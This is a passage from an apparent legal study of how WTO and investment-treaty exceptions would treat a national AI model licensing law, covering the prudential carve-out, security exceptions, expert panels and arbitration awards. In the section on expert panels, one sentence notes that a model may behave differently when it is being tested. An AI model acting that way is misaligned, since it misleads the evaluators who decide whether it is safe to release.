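Finally, the regulator should tell a developer why it intends to refuse a licence, let the developer respond, and then give a written decision that an independent body can review. Explaining a refusal is harder for AI than for shrimp imports, because a full explanation may describe how to make a model help with a weapon. The regulator could give the full reasons to the developer and the reviewing body in confidence and publish a summary, which should still include which test the model failed and what the developer can do to pass it.

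## Clauses against avoiding commitments

The prudential carve-out has no chapeau. Its main protection against abuse is the anti-avoidance sentence, which no tribunal has interpreted. A state that copied the carve-out for AI would take on a condition whose meaning is unsettled. Proposed readings range from one that cancels the exception to one that gives the sentence no effect.

### What the words say

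The sentence opens "Where such measures do not conform with the provisions of the Agreement". "Such measures" are those a state has taken for prudential reasons, so a panel reaches this sentence only after the state has shown such a reason. Barbee and Lester call the opening redundant, because the carve-out already applies "notwithstanding" the rest of the GATS and a measure that complies needs no exception.

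These measures "shall not be used as a means of avoiding" the state's commitments or obligations. Commitments are the promises in its schedule, while obligations include its general duties. "Used" could cover how officials apply a law as well as the decision to pass it. "As a means of" suggests a purpose. By contrast, the chapeau's test is whether the way a state applies a measure "would constitute a means" of discrimination, which can happen unintentionally.

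"Avoiding" is the hardest word to interpret. In a loose sense, a state avoids a commitment whenever it breaks it. But lawyers usually use the word for getting round a duty, as in tax avoidance. The argument that the sentence cancels the exception works only if "avoiding" has the loose sense.

### Whether the sentence cancels the exception

Wallach and Tucker argue in their 2010 memo for Public Citizen that the clause against avoiding commitments allows prudential measures only if they break none of the GATS rules. On this reading, the carve-out would never help a state, because a state needs it only when its measure breaks a rule. Public Citizen had already called the clause "self-cancelling" in 2009.

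The best support for this view is the principle that every part of a treaty must have some effect. The sentence applies to measures that breach the agreement, and it forbids something. If it doesn't forbid the breach, its defenders need to explain what it does forbid, and for years they were vague about that. Wallach and Tucker also cite two University of Zurich scholars, who doubted that the carve-out protects limits on moving capital across borders. The European Communities had asked Chile to drop a rule requiring foreign investors to get the central bank's permission to take profits home, because they thought such rules breached the GATS article on payments and transfers. If the sentence still holds states to that article, governments can't rely on the exception in a currency crisis, when they would want it. tralac also thinks that capital controls might have difficulty satisfying the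 sentence.

Barbee and Lester reply that the self-cancelling reading "may be a stretch". They treat the first sentence of the carve-out as an ordinary exception, and the second as adding the condition that the prudential purpose be genuine and not a cover for protectionism. A weakness of their account is that it gives the opening words no effect. But the principle of effectiveness counts more heavily against Public Citizen's reading, which gives effect to one clause by depriving the whole preceding sentence of effect.

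Governments have generally sided with Barbee and Lester. In 2012 Geithner called the sentence an anti-abuse provision and said this was the standard interpretation. Around the same time Ecuador asked the WTO's financial services committee to clarify the rules. Canada, the EU, the United States and Costa Rica answered that members already had enough room to regulate, and the EU warned that interpreting the carve-out might narrow it. None of them explained what would count as avoidance, which Ecuador reasonably wanted to know.

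The 2016 appeal ruling in the Argentine case made the self-cancelling reading very hard to defend. The judges cited the anti-avoidance sentence to support their finding that the carve-out can excuse a breach of any GATS duty, because the sentence refers to breaches of "the provisions of the Agreement" without limiting which ones. A sentence that cancelled the exception could not support that finding. The judges weren't answering Public Citizen, but a later panel would find it difficult to agree with both. In 2015, Tucker made the more modest claim that the sentence is the harsher hurdle for a defending state, which could well be true.

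At the other extreme, some scholars think the sentence does not limit the carve-out at all, because the GATS preamble recognises the right to regulate. In *Zulässigkeit und Grenzen von protektionistischen Maßnahmen zugunsten des Finanzsektors im WTO-Recht*, a German study of protectionist measures for banks, Rospert (2025) rejects this view for the good reason that a preamble can help a panel interpret a condition but can't remove one.

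### The European and American readings

The European Union compared the sentence to the chapeau and proposed asking whether the measure, "as it is effectively applied", genuinely pursues a prudential aim or serves to avoid commitments. The case for this approach is that states can abuse any exception in much the same ways, and WTO judges have spent decades working out how to recognise abuse. Good faith also governs the exercise of treaty rights generally, however a particular clause is worded. Rospert agrees and considers it too formalistic to reject the comparison because the words differ. Even Panama and Argentina agreed that academic writers had equated the sentence with a duty of good faith.

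The United States read the sentence as a narrow ban on taking a measure to circumvent commitments. USTR pointed out that the sentence names none of the abuses listed in the chapeau. WTO judges have always tied their chapeau tests to the chapeau's exact words, so those tests should not apply to a clause that is worded differently. The rejected drafts of 1990 and 1991 support this argument. Surprisingly, so does Tucker, who has also argued that negotiators chose not to use the chapeau's language and that different words in a treaty should have different meanings.

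The two readings are closer than they look. The EU's proposed test is whether the aim is genuine, not whether every distinction in the law is justified. The American reading also covers what a state does after it adopts a law, because the GATS defines a measure to include individual decisions and administrative action. Trujillo (2015) notes in *Demystifying the Prudential Carve-out* that even applying a general law counts as a measure. If a regulator refuses a foreign developer a licence in order to protect a local rival, the refusal is itself a measure that the state has taken to escape its commitments.

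The American test and the chapeau test give different results if a panel extends the comparison with the chapeau to the chapeau's case law. Brazil exempted its neighbours' retreaded tyres to comply with a regional ruling, and this failed the chapeau test. It would pass the American test, because nobody suggested that Brazil was trying to escape its WTO commitments.

The American reading fits the text better here, because a government that obeys a court is not using its law as a means of avoiding anything. That reading would be a weak safeguard on its own, but it seems reasonable alongside the 2015 panel's requirement that a measure be rationally related to its aim.

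### What the Argentine panel left open

The panel did not interpret the sentence because Argentina had already lost on the words "for prudential reasons", as the WTO report's conclusions show. Rospert suspects that the panel mainly wanted to avoid a politically sensitive discussion, but panels often don't decide points that would not change the result.

Rospert makes a better point about the effect of the ruling. Many scholars had derived the requirement of a rational relationship from the anti-avoidance sentence, but the panel derived it from the word "for" in the first sentence. If later panels follow this consistently, Rospert argues, the anti-avoidance sentence becomes redundant. This seems too strong. A regulator might set its capability threshold just above the best domestic model to spare the local developer. The law would still keep dangerous models off the market, so it would contribute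 to safety and pass the test in the first sentence, but the anti-avoidance sentence could still apply.

It is unclear who would have to prove avoidance. The appeal judges listed the sentence among the requirements for a measure, which suggests that the defending state bears the burden. Brazil took this view as a third party, according to the addendum to the WTO panel report, and Panama argued that Argentina had failed to show that its measures were not a means of evasion. Applied literally, this burden would require a state to prove that it did not intend to avoid its commitments. A panel would more likely accept a basic explanation from the state and then expect the complainant to point to signs of abuse.

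The anti-avoidance sentence could also bring a necessity test back into the carve-out, though this is undecided. Under Rospert's preferred interpretation, a discriminatory measure would be lawful only if the discrimination was needed for financial stability and no milder measure was available. Rospert accepts that the panel's rejection of a necessity requirement makes this unworkable in practice, but thinks that good faith leaves some room for similar considerations. An AI clause that omitted the word "necessary" but copied the anti-avoidance sentence could therefore still face a necessity test.

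### How a panel could infer avoidance

Governments rarely admit that they are trying to escape a treaty, so a panel has to infer avoidance from what it can observe, including the design of the measure. The 2015 panel examined design for a rational relationship, but Panama also used the flaw in Argentina's list of countries as evidence of avoidance. A bad design could be a mistake, so it is better evidence of avoidance if the gaps in a law keep favouring the same firms.

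It therefore matters who benefits from a measure. Rospert's main example is a government that rescues only domestically owned banks. Banks lend heavily to each other, so a foreign-owned bank's collapse can do as much damage as a local one's, and excluding it from the rescue makes it more fragile. In some countries, depositors moved their money from foreign banks to domestic ones because state guarantees favoured domestic banks. Rospert rejects the argument that the parent company's home country should pay for the rescue, because a subsidiary is a separate business that the host country licenses and supervises. The exclusion would make sense only if foreign banks mattered less to the financial system, which is rarely true.

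For an AI law, a panel could compare licensing times and refusal rates for local and foreign developers. But with only a dozen or so developers above the threshold, the comparison would prove little by itself, so the panel would also need to look at the reasons for each decision.

The timing of a measure can also suggest avoidance. Some authors argue that a discriminatory rescue becomes avoidance if it continues after the crisis has passed. That argument has been harder to maintain since the 2015 panel accepted that prudential measures can be permanent, so an AI licensing law is not suspicious merely because it is long-lasting. It would be much more suspicious if the regulator lifted a ban on a type of model in the same week that a local company launched one.

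Exemptions can be the clearest evidence of avoidance, particularly if the state has no safety reason for them. Official statements also count, but one legislator's boast about beating foreign rivals is weak evidence of why a whole parliament passed a law. Internal advice from before the law was drafted would be more informative, especially if technical staff recommended one threshold and ministers chose another.

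### A law with safety and industrial motives

Argentina openly gave mixed motives for part of its reinsurance regime. By Panama's account, approved foreign reinsurers could take on risks below $50 million only if the local market could not cover them. Argentina defended its limits on foreign reinsurance as a way to build a more robust and competitive domestic sector that could cope with systemic risks, and said a panel should take account of its position as a developing country. This argument is plausible in part, because a country that relies entirely on foreign reinsurers could lose its cover in a crisis, but it would also justify almost any protection for local firms. The panel dismissed Panama's market access claims for other reasons, so it never had to rule on the argument.

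A minister might present the sample licensing law as a way both to protect the public and to give the country's own developers time to catch up. Under Public Citizen's reading, every provision that breaches the treaty fails, whatever the minister said. Under the other two readings, a panel would have to decide how much of an industrial motive is too much. Rospert, following other scholars, sets the limit at measures that serve protectionist aims exclusively or mainly. This standard is sensible because few laws have only one motive, but a panel should apply it to each provision separately. Otherwise, a protectionist waiting period could survive because the same law contains a sincere testing requirement.

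| Provision | EU reading | US reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same safety tests for every developer above the threshold | Passes if officials apply them evenly | Passes |
| Threshold just above the best domestic model, with no technical reason | Probably fails | Probably fails |
| 90-day wait, which the minister praised for helping local firms | Doubtful unless the state can show what it adds to safety | Doubtful for the same reason |
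| Exemption for a neighbouring country's firms, ordered by a regional tribunal | Could fail if the panel borrows the chapeau case law | Passes |

A safety rule can benefit domestic industry without being a way to avoid commitments. A government may hope that strict tests will make its AI industry more trusted or create work for local evaluators. That is compatible with national treatment as long as foreign firms can compete on equal terms. It becomes a problem if the state adopted the provision mainly to give domestic firms an advantage. The state's best defence would be evidence that it would have adopted the same provision without any local developers to help.

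### The sentence in later agreements

Negotiators have copied the sentence many times without settling what it means. It appears almost unchanged in the 2012 American model investment treaty and the United States–Korea trade agreement. Trujillo reports that Japan's recent agreements, including the 2014 one with Australia, reproduce the GATS carve-out almost word for word, while the EU and the European Free Trade Association prefer a weaker exception. Some Canadian investment treaties, such as the one with the Czech Republic, leave out the sentence and instead require measures to be "reasonable".

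Governments may copy the sentence partly because they fear implying that the old wording is defective. A US Treasury official told members of Congress that changing it in future treaties could affect the interpretation of existing ones. Barbee and Lester doubt this, and point out that governments could clarify the existing treaties as well. The sentence is also in investment treaties, so the first tribunal to interpret it might be three arbitrators hearing a company's claim for compensation, rather than a WTO panel.

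The sentence also appears in an agreement on electronic commerce that a large group of WTO members published in July 2024, without the support of the United States. In 2025 the agreement's supporters asked to add it to the WTO's rules, which requires the consensus of all members. India was among those that objected. Without consensus, the agreement can bind only the governments that choose to join it, and they can't enforce it through WTO panels.

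Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, criticised the prudential clause in a negotiating draft as "too contingent". It argued that the clause is not really an exception if measures that breach the agreement can't be used to avoid its obligations. This repeats the self-cancelling objection and has the same weakness. Bot Populi's case for a more explicit carve-out for AI in finance is stronger, since a regulator that wanted to restrict automated lending, for example, would face all the uncertainties described above. A clearer prudential clause would still not protect a general AI licensing law, because the clause is about financial regulation.

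The draft also adopted the security exceptions of the WTO's goods and services agreements. Both cover nuclear materials, military supplies, and measures taken in wartime or in an "emergency in international relations". Bot Populi calls the exceptions extremely limited, but its list leaves out these emergencies. A government worried about an AI model that could disable hospitals in peacetime would still have to argue that this was such an emergency.

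## Who decides: self-judging clauses, security exceptions and expert panels

Every test so far leaves the final judgement to a trade panel, usually three people who may know little about AI. A self-judging clause, best known from the security exceptions, instead lets the defending state decide part of its own case. Other clauses require panellists who know the subject, or let the two governments' regulators decide whether an exception applies before a tribunal does. Financial treaties already use both.

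### *Russia – Traffic in Transit*

GATS Article XIV bis closely follows the 1947 security exception for trade in goods. A state may take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to services that supply a military establishment, relates to nuclear materials, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

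A WTO panel first interpreted these words in 2019, after Ukraine complained that Russia was restricting the transit of Ukrainian goods to Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic. Trucks and trains had to detour through Belarus, and some goods could not cross Russia at all. Russia hardly defended the restrictions. It argued that the panel had no jurisdiction, because a state that invokes the exception judges for itself whether all its conditions are met. The United States, as a third party, accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but said there were no legal criteria by which it could judge the matter. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato et al., 2025) reproduces much of the ruling.

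The panel noted that "which it considers" could cover only whether the action is necessary, or also what the state's essential security interests are, or even whether one of the listed situations exists. It rejected the broadest reading because the list is meant to limit the state's discretion, and it could not do so if the state alone decided whether a listed situation existed. The drafting history supported this conclusion. In 1947 the American delegate had warned that, if the exception was too broad, countries would use it for measures "which really have a commercial purpose".

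The panel's review had five steps:

1. It decided for itself whether there was an emergency, meaning armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not count.
2. It checked that the state had acted during the emergency.
3. It let the state define its own essential security interests, but required it to do so in good faith and to describe them well enough to show that they were genuine. The less the situation resembles a war, the more detail the state must give.
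4. It asked whether the measures were so remote from the emergency that the state could not plausibly have adopted them to protect those interests.
5. It left the question of necessity to the state.

Russia passed the panel's test easily. It never stated its security interests outright, and it described the emergency partly through a hypothetical question to avoid disclosing information. The panel filled the gaps with public facts, including a United Nations resolution that recognised the armed conflict. The American delegate later complained that the panel had made Russia's case for it, which seems a fair description.

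An AI regulator shouldn't expect the same help, because much of its evidence would be confidential test results. The security exception also lets a state withhold information it considers too sensitive to disclose. But governments disagree on how this affects the burden of proof, according to *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), a trade law blog post.

The plausibility test is weak, but a state can fail it. In a 2020 case, Qatar complained that Saudi Arabia was letting a pirate broadcaster, beoutQ, steal the programmes of the Qatari company beIN. The panel accepted that there was an emergency, since Saudi Arabia had cut all relations with Qatar. It also accepted measures that stopped beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers, because they fitted a policy of ending contact with Qataris. But the refusal to prosecute beoutQ failed the test, because Saudi Arabia could have prosecuted it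 without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also harmed other rights holders, including European football leagues. Saudi Arabia appealed, and the two states later settled, so WTO members never adopted the ruling.

### The steel and aluminium tariffs

In 2018 the United States imposed additional duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained. The United States argued that the panel could not review its decision. It added only late in the case that its measures had in any event responded to an emergency, mainly worldwide overcapacity in the two industries.

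The panel ruled against it in December 2022, holding that an emergency in international relations must be at least comparable to war in gravity. Harm to American steelmakers was a domestic matter. Overcapacity was international, but governments were discussing it in bodies such as the G20, and the panel took this cooperation as a sign that there was no emergency. In its report on China's complaint, the WTO (2022) recommended that the United States bring its measures into line with its obligations.

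USTR (2022) replied that the WTO had no authority to second-guess a member's response to security threats, and that the government did not intend to remove the duties in response to the rulings. The United States then appealed, which put the disputes on hold indefinitely because no appeal judges were in office (the law firm Wiley, *United States Notifies Intent to Appeal WTO Panel Reports on Section 232*). In September 2026 the United States blocked the selection of new judges for the 100th time (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*).

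The ruling might have gone differently if the United States had named another emergency. *Some Questions after the WTO Panel Reports on the U.S. Section 232* (2022) raises the question of what the panel would have done if Washington had said it needed the steel because of tensions with China or the war in Ukraine. This seems a weakness in the panel's approach, since a government can nearly always find a serious international tension to cite. Panels would then have to rely mostly on the plausibility test to limit use of the exception.

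### The American case against review

In a December paper on WTO reform, USTR (2025) argues that only a state can judge what its security interests are, whether they are essential and what it needs to do to protect them. This is convincing, and the 2019 panel largely agreed. But the argument does not cover whether an emergency exists, which outsiders can judge at least roughly.

In *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (March 2026), USTR asks members to adopt a binding interpretation under which each state decides for itself whether a listed situation exists. A panel would only record that the state had invoked the exception. USTR adds that litigation over security is futile because no ruling will change a government's mind. The steel case supports this prediction, but a government's refusal to change its mind is a weak reason to stop asking whether its measure is lawful.

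Members are unlikely to agree to the interpretation because it would need a three-quarters majority, and the EU, Canada, Australia and Mexico were among those that welcomed or accepted the idea of review in 2019. The WTO's General Council made no decisions on reform at its October 2026 meeting, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

An earlier American proposal, from December 2024, offered trading partners more. It would also have barred panels from reviewing security claims, but it pointed to the "non-violation" complaint, which lets a state seek to rebalance concessions without a finding of breach. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asks whether the current administration still holds this view, which the March paper does not address.

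### Whether AI safety fits the lists

Security exceptions differ a good deal between agreements, as the texts that Weiler and colleagues reproduce show.

| Agreement | Situations in which a state may act | Fit with the sample licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| GATS | Provisioning the military; nuclear materials; war or other emergency in international relations | Poor in peacetime |
| CETA (Canada and the EU) | Similar, but also covers technology and economic activities that supply a military "or other security establishment" | Poor, since the law concerns models for the public |
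| RCEP (China, Japan, Australia and 12 other Asia-Pacific countries) | Adds the protection of critical public infrastructure, and national emergencies | Good for tests of hacking ability |
| USMCA | No list; any measure a party considers necessary to protect its own essential security interests | Good for the gravest dangers |

Under the GATS, a regulator might defend refusing to license a model that explains how to enrich uranium, because the refusal would relate to nuclear materials, but that defense would not cover a model that helps someone grow a pathogen. The emergency clause is a worse fit because the state must act during an emergency, and the sample law is meant to prevent one. *Security Exceptions Redux* (2024) observes that every WTO security dispute up to then had been decided under the emergency clause, so panels have said little about the scope of the other two situations.

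The state could argue that rivalry over AI is a heightened tension. That argument might work for a country whose hostile neighbour is using AI to attack its power grid. It is less plausible for Canada refusing a licence to a Californian company, because Canada would have to describe its relations with an ally as close to war. Any cooperation on AI safety would also count against the claim, as talks on overcapacity did in the steel case. Serious efforts to negotiate help a defence under the chapeau, so a state preparing both arguments would strengthen one and weaken the other by negotiating.

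Canada would do much better under the USMCA, where it could act without an emergency if it considered the measure necessary for its essential security interests. The 2019 panel took these interests to mean protecting a state's territory and people from external threats and maintaining law and public order at home. Preventing a biological attack clearly qualifies, but protecting teenagers from a harmful chatbot probably doesn't. The United States would find it awkward to complain, since it maintains that nobody can review such a claim, but it could still respond with security tariffs of its own.

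A government that stretched the GATS security exception to cover AI safety rules would probably lose a dispute, as the United States did, unless it blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges. If it won, other states could use the same argument for batteries, medicines or food. The 2019 panel noted that most governments that had invoked the emergency clause were facing armed conflict or acute crises, and had kept economic disputes separate. Countries that rely on exports benefit from that restraint. A security claim would also let AI regulators avoid showing that their tests work, and they need that evidence to persuade other governments to adopt similar rules.

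### A self-judging clause for AI and the protectionism objection

Negotiators could instead write a new exception for measures that a state "considers necessary" for AI safety. If a panel read it as the 2019 panel read the security exception, most of the sample law would pass. The complaining state could no longer defeat the 90-day wait by pointing to Anthropic's 14 days, because the regulator would be entitled to choose between them. It could also refuse a licence on incomplete evidence, as long as the refusal had some plausible connection to a danger it had described.

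But bad rules would also pass the plausibility test. A threshold set just above the best domestic model would pass it as easily as it would pass the 2015 panel's test of a rational relationship. The panel would have to rely on good faith, and the 2019 panel gave only one clear example of bad faith, which was a state relabelling trade interests as security interests. Without documents that reveal the motive, the complaining state would struggle to prove such relabelling. It could more easily challenge an exemption for a domestic start-up if the panel examined the exemption separately from the licence requirement, as the panel in the Saudi case did with the refusal to prosecute.

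The main objection to clauses that nobody can review is that every government has firms that want protection, and a minister who has to satisfy only himself will sooner or later give it to them. The steel tariffs are the obvious evidence, since they covered imports from allies and the official case for them rested largely on the health of the domestic industry.

The history before 2018 is more reassuring. For 70 years governments had a security exception that many of them regarded as theirs alone to judge, and few used it for ordinary protection. One explanation is reciprocity, because a state that abuses a clause invites others to abuse it against its own exporters. But reciprocity would only weakly restrain the sample state, which has few AI developers and would lose little if every other country shut out foreign models on invented safety grounds. The United States and China would lose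 the most, and they are the states whose agreement matters.

The objection seems strong enough to rule out a fully self-judging AI exception, but not a partly self-judging one. A panel could let the regulator decide whether a law is necessary and still check that the danger is of a kind the treaty names and that the law treats equally dangerous foreign and domestic models alike. It could check for equal treatment largely from the text of the law and the licensing records, without judging the science.

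### Panels that know the subject

Financial regulators won a requirement, in paragraph 4 of the GATS financial annex, that panels on prudential issues have "the necessary expertise relevant to the specific financial service under dispute". An insurance specialist would not be enough for a case about derivatives.

Trujillo argues that this requirement can give the carve-out content that its wording lacks. He reads the carve-out as requiring only a reasonable connection between a prudential measure's means and ends. Experts can make this vague standard more precise by drawing on what supervisors know about keeping individual firms sound and protecting the financial system as a whole. AI evaluators have much less agreed knowledge, so an expert panel would bring better judgement to an AI case but could not simply apply the field's accepted practice.

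A 1994 ministerial decision already requires panels on service sectors other than finance to have expertise relevant to the sector concerned. In a dispute over an AI licence, that sector might be computer services, and a panellist could know the software market well without ever having seen a test for dangerous capabilities. An AI clause should therefore require experience in evaluating AI systems or in regulating hazardous technologies.

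Few people would qualify as expert panelists. The most likely candidates work at government testing bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofit evaluators such as METR, universities or AI developers. WTO rules also bar citizens of the disputing states, and of third parties to the case, unless the disputing states agree otherwise. The United States, China and the EU join many disputes as third parties, and most leading AI researchers probably work in one of the three. Because the rule is based on citizenship, an Indian researcher in California could serve, but it would still exclude much of the field.

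Experts' ties to developers are also a problem. Bank supervisors have often worked in banking, but there are thousands of banks and only about a dozen developers above the EU's threshold. A ruling on one developer's licence could affect all of them, so even a rival's employee has a stake. Evaluators who have never worked for a developer usually depend on one for access to its models. Experts could also be biased against developers, for example if they left one in protest at its safety practices.

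In a later round of the hormones dispute, WTO appeal judges held in 2008 that a panel had treated the European Communities unfairly by consulting two scientists who had taken part in the assessments that the Europeans were contesting. By the same logic, nobody who tested the model in dispute, or designed the test it failed, should judge the case or advise the panel.

Banning everyone a developer has ever paid would exclude most of the people who have examined a leading model from the inside. It would be better to exclude only people who now work for, contract with or hold shares in a developer, and to require the rest to disclose past ties. Two trade lawyers and one technical panellist might be enough. The panel could also take advice from outside experts. Both sides can question those experts openly, but they can't hear what a panellist tells colleagues in private.

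For the sample law, expertise would matter most where the regulator refuses a licence because it can't tell whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested. An evaluator would recognise this as a known problem, but a lawyer might take it for an excuse. An expert might also be quicker to notice that a threshold is out of date. But expert panellists apply the same legal test as other panellists, so under the general exceptions the regulator would still have to show that its measure was necessary.

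### Joint decisions by regulators

Some American treaties take the question away from the tribunal altogether, at least for a while. Article 20 of the 2012 American model investment treaty applies when a foreign investor claims compensation and the host state pleads the prudential exception. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Within 120 days of the claim, the host state asks the financial authorities of both countries for a joint determination of whether, and how far, the exception is a valid defence. The arbitration stops in the meantime.
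2. The authorities consult each other and try in good faith to agree. If they do, their decision binds the tribunal.
3. If they have not agreed within a further 120 days, the tribunal decides.

When the authorities disagree, the investor's claim continues, but the two sides must try to appoint arbitrators who know financial law or practice. The tribunal must not draw any conclusion from the lack of agreement. The investor's home state can make submissions on the exception, and if it makes none, the tribunal presumes that its position is consistent with the host state's.

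The USMCA has a variant for disputes between American or Mexican investors and the other country's government. If the authorities fail to agree on whether the exception applies, either government can ask for a state-to-state panel to decide, and the panel's decision binds the investor's tribunal.

Suppose the sample state had a treaty with an AI version of the American procedure, and a developer claimed compensation for a refused licence. The state's AI regulator would ask its foreign counterpart to confirm that the refusal was a safety measure. If the counterpart ran a similar licensing system, it would have good reason to agree, because it might need the same favour later. The two regulators could also share confidential test results that neither would want to show to three private arbitrators, which is probably the best use of the procedure.

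This arrangement would work less well between the sample state and the United States, which has no AI model licensing system of its own to protect. It is also unclear which agency would speak for the United States. The model treaty names the Treasury as the financial authority for banking, but for insurance it names the Trade Representative's office, working with the Commerce Department. If an AI clause followed the insurance example, the state would be asking for approval from the office that negotiates American trade deals. A state should therefore insist that the treaty name a technical agency on each side, but should still expect disagreement.

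Joint decisions also have drawbacks for investors. The developer takes no part in the talks between the authorities, and the model treaty does not require the authorities to give reasons. Two governments could settle a licensing case as part of a bargain over something else, such as tariffs. Since the host state's authority is unlikely to agree that its own defence fails, a joint decision will almost always favour the host state. The home authority's consent is then the only check against protectionism, but it has some value because the home government normally wants its companies to be able to sell abroad.

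The device adds little in a WTO dispute, because the complainant is the developer's home government, which has already decided that the exception does not apply. An early exchange between regulators might still prevent some cases. Under the American model, a disagreement delays the case against the sample state by up to eight months. The case then goes before an ordinary tribunal with better-informed arbitrators, and the wording of the exception matters as much as before.

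## Compensation claims and retaliation that exceptions leave open

If a WTO panel accepts that an exception covers a law, the state can normally keep the law and owes nothing. Investment arbitrators can accept that an exception applies and still order the state to compensate companies that the law harmed. Some trade agreements also let other governments retaliate against measures the agreement permits, and a powerful government can impose tariffs without bringing a dispute.

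### *Eco Oro v. Colombia*

In 2007 Eco Oro, a Canadian mining company, obtained a concession for a gold and silver deposit in the Colombian Andes. The concession overlapped a páramo, a high-mountain ecosystem that absorbs and stores water. IISD's *Majority in Eco Oro v. Colombia finds violation of minimum standard* (2021), a case report from a sustainable development think tank, recounts the dispute. Colombia banned mining in páramos in 2010. In 2014 it published a map that put about 55% of the concession inside the protected area, with exceptions that would have let some mining continue. The Constitutional Court struck down the exceptions in 2016 and the whole map in 2017, because the government had not consulted the public. When the arbitrators ruled in September 2021, Colombia still had not drawn a new boundary.

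Eco Oro claimed $696 million under the Canada-Colombia free trade agreement, according to InforMEA. Its expropriation claim failed. The arbitrators agreed that the company had lost a substantial part of its rights, but a majority held that Colombia had acted in good faith and without discrimination to protect the environment. The majority also considered the precautionary principle when judging whether the measures were proportionate, which is encouraging for AI regulators.

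A different majority found that Colombia had breached the "minimum standard of treatment", the floor that customary international law sets for how states treat foreign investors. In the decision, published on italaw, the majority accepted that a state may change its rules even if this costs investors a lot, but faulted Colombia for never giving the company a clear answer. Colombia's mining ministry encouraged the project while its environment ministry was supposed to protect the páramo. After the court struck down the map, the environment minister said no licences were possible nearby until a new boundary existed. Officials still refused to extend the company's deadline for submitting its plans, although the government was asking for eight more months to finish the boundary. The majority called this "arbitrary vacillation and inaction".

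Colombia also relied on Article 2201(3) of the agreement, which resembles the general exceptions in the GATT. Nothing in the agreement, it says, prevents a state from "adopting or enforcing measures necessary" to protect life or health, as long as the state does not discriminate arbitrarily. The tribunal read this as permission to keep the measure, but not to avoid paying for it. It had three main reasons:

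- The treaty's annex on expropriation says expressly when an environmental measure creates no liability. If the drafters had wanted the same result here, they would have said so.
- The same annex accepts that an environmental measure can, in rare circumstances, be an expropriation. This would make little sense if the exception ruled out every claim.
- The United Nations International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leave open whether a state with an excuse for breaking its obligations must still pay for the damage.

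The comparison with the annex is a fairly good argument. The third reason is weaker, because the Commission's articles deal with excuses under general law, such as necessity, whereas a treaty exception can limit the promise itself. The tribunal's reading also gives the exception almost no effect, because it only permits the state to keep the law, and investment tribunals normally award money rather than order states to repeal laws.

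Canada, the company's home state, told the tribunal that a measure within the exception does not breach the treaty or create liability. Colombia agreed, so the arbitrators rejected a reading shared by both parties to the treaty. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *New Generation Investment Treaties and Environmental Exceptions* (2022) adds that the ruling conflicts with the accepted understanding of the GATT clause on which the exception was based. Canada's view deserved more weight than the tribunal gave it, since a government has little reason to argue against its own company unless it believes the argument. But an earlier tribunal, in *Bear Creek v. Peru*, had read an identical provision the same way as the arbitrators did here.

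Colombia might have lost on the exception anyway. The exception doesn't cover arbitrary discrimination, and the conduct that breached the treaty was mostly a failure to act, which is hard to describe as a measure "necessary" to protect a páramo. The tribunal could have rejected the defence on those narrow grounds, but it chose a broader one that would also defeat the defence for a well-run safety law.

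The final award of July 2024 gave Eco Oro no damages because the company had not proved that it would have received an environmental licence if Colombia had treated it properly, according to Latham & Watkins' *Republic of Colombia Achieves Third Victory in Páramos Mining Ban Dispute* (2024), an account by Colombia's own lawyers. Mealey's *ICSID Publishes No-Damages Award In Mining Company Claim Against Colombia* (2024) reports that Colombia did have to indemnify the company for certain tax liabilities. A year later Eco Oro applied to annul the award (Transnational Dispute Management's *Eco Oro Minerals Corp v The Republic of Colombia* (2025)). By then Colombia had been defending the case for more than eight years.

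### The opposite reading in *Continental Casualty v. Argentina*

An earlier tribunal had interpreted a similar clause in the state's favour. Continental Casualty, an American insurer, owned an Argentine company that sold workers' compensation insurance. During the financial crisis of 2001 and 2002, Argentina froze bank deposits, converted dollar assets into pesos at a poor rate and defaulted on its debts. The investment treaty between the United States and Argentina "shall not preclude" measures "necessary" for public order or essential security interests.

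The 2008 award, published by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, held that a measure meeting those conditions lies outside the treaty's obligations, so there is no breach and the investor cannot claim damages. The tribunal distinguished this from the excuse of necessity in general international law, which has much stricter conditions and applies only after a state has broken an obligation. The *Eco Oro* tribunal blurred this distinction by relying on the International Law Commission's articles.

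The tribunal also had to decide what "necessary" meant. Because the clause resembled the GATT exceptions, the tribunal borrowed the WTO's test, including the comparison with reasonably available alternatives, as IISD's *Continental Casualty v. Argentina* (2011) explains. It did not let Argentina decide for itself whether the exception applied, but allowed it a significant margin of discretion. Argentina did not have to wait for total collapse, since there was "no point in having such protection if there is nothing left to protect". An AI regulator could make the same argument for acting before a catastrophe.

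The only measure that failed was Argentina's December 2004 offer to replace certain treasury bills on terms that imposed heavy losses and made holders give up their legal rights. By then the economy was recovering, so the emergency no longer justified such terms. According to Vis-Dunbar (2008), Argentina owed $2.8 million plus interest, out of $112 million sought, in *Continental Casualty Company v. the Argentine Republic*. IISD puts the company's claimed losses at $46.4 million. An AI regulator that justifies a strict rule by an emergency should therefore expect to relax the rule when the emergency passes.

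Other tribunals rejected Argentina's defence in cases over the same crisis. Martin and Mercurio report that the committees that reviewed two of these awards, *CMS* and *Sempra*, read the clause as allowing measures without compensation. The *CMS* committee annulled only one part of the award, although Martin and Mercurio describe both awards as annulled. It thought the tribunal had misapplied the exception, but such committees can't correct ordinary legal errors, so Argentina still had to pay about $133 million.

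The clauses in *Continental Casualty* and *Eco Oro* are nearly identical, with the first providing that the treaty does not "preclude" necessary measures and the second that it does not "prevent" them. The surrounding articles explain part of the difference in outcome, but much of it seems to come from the arbitrators. No appeal court can reconcile their decisions, so a state can't rely on either reading unless the treaty specifies whether a measure within the exception requires compensation.

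### *Fireman's Fund v. Mexico* and limits on claims

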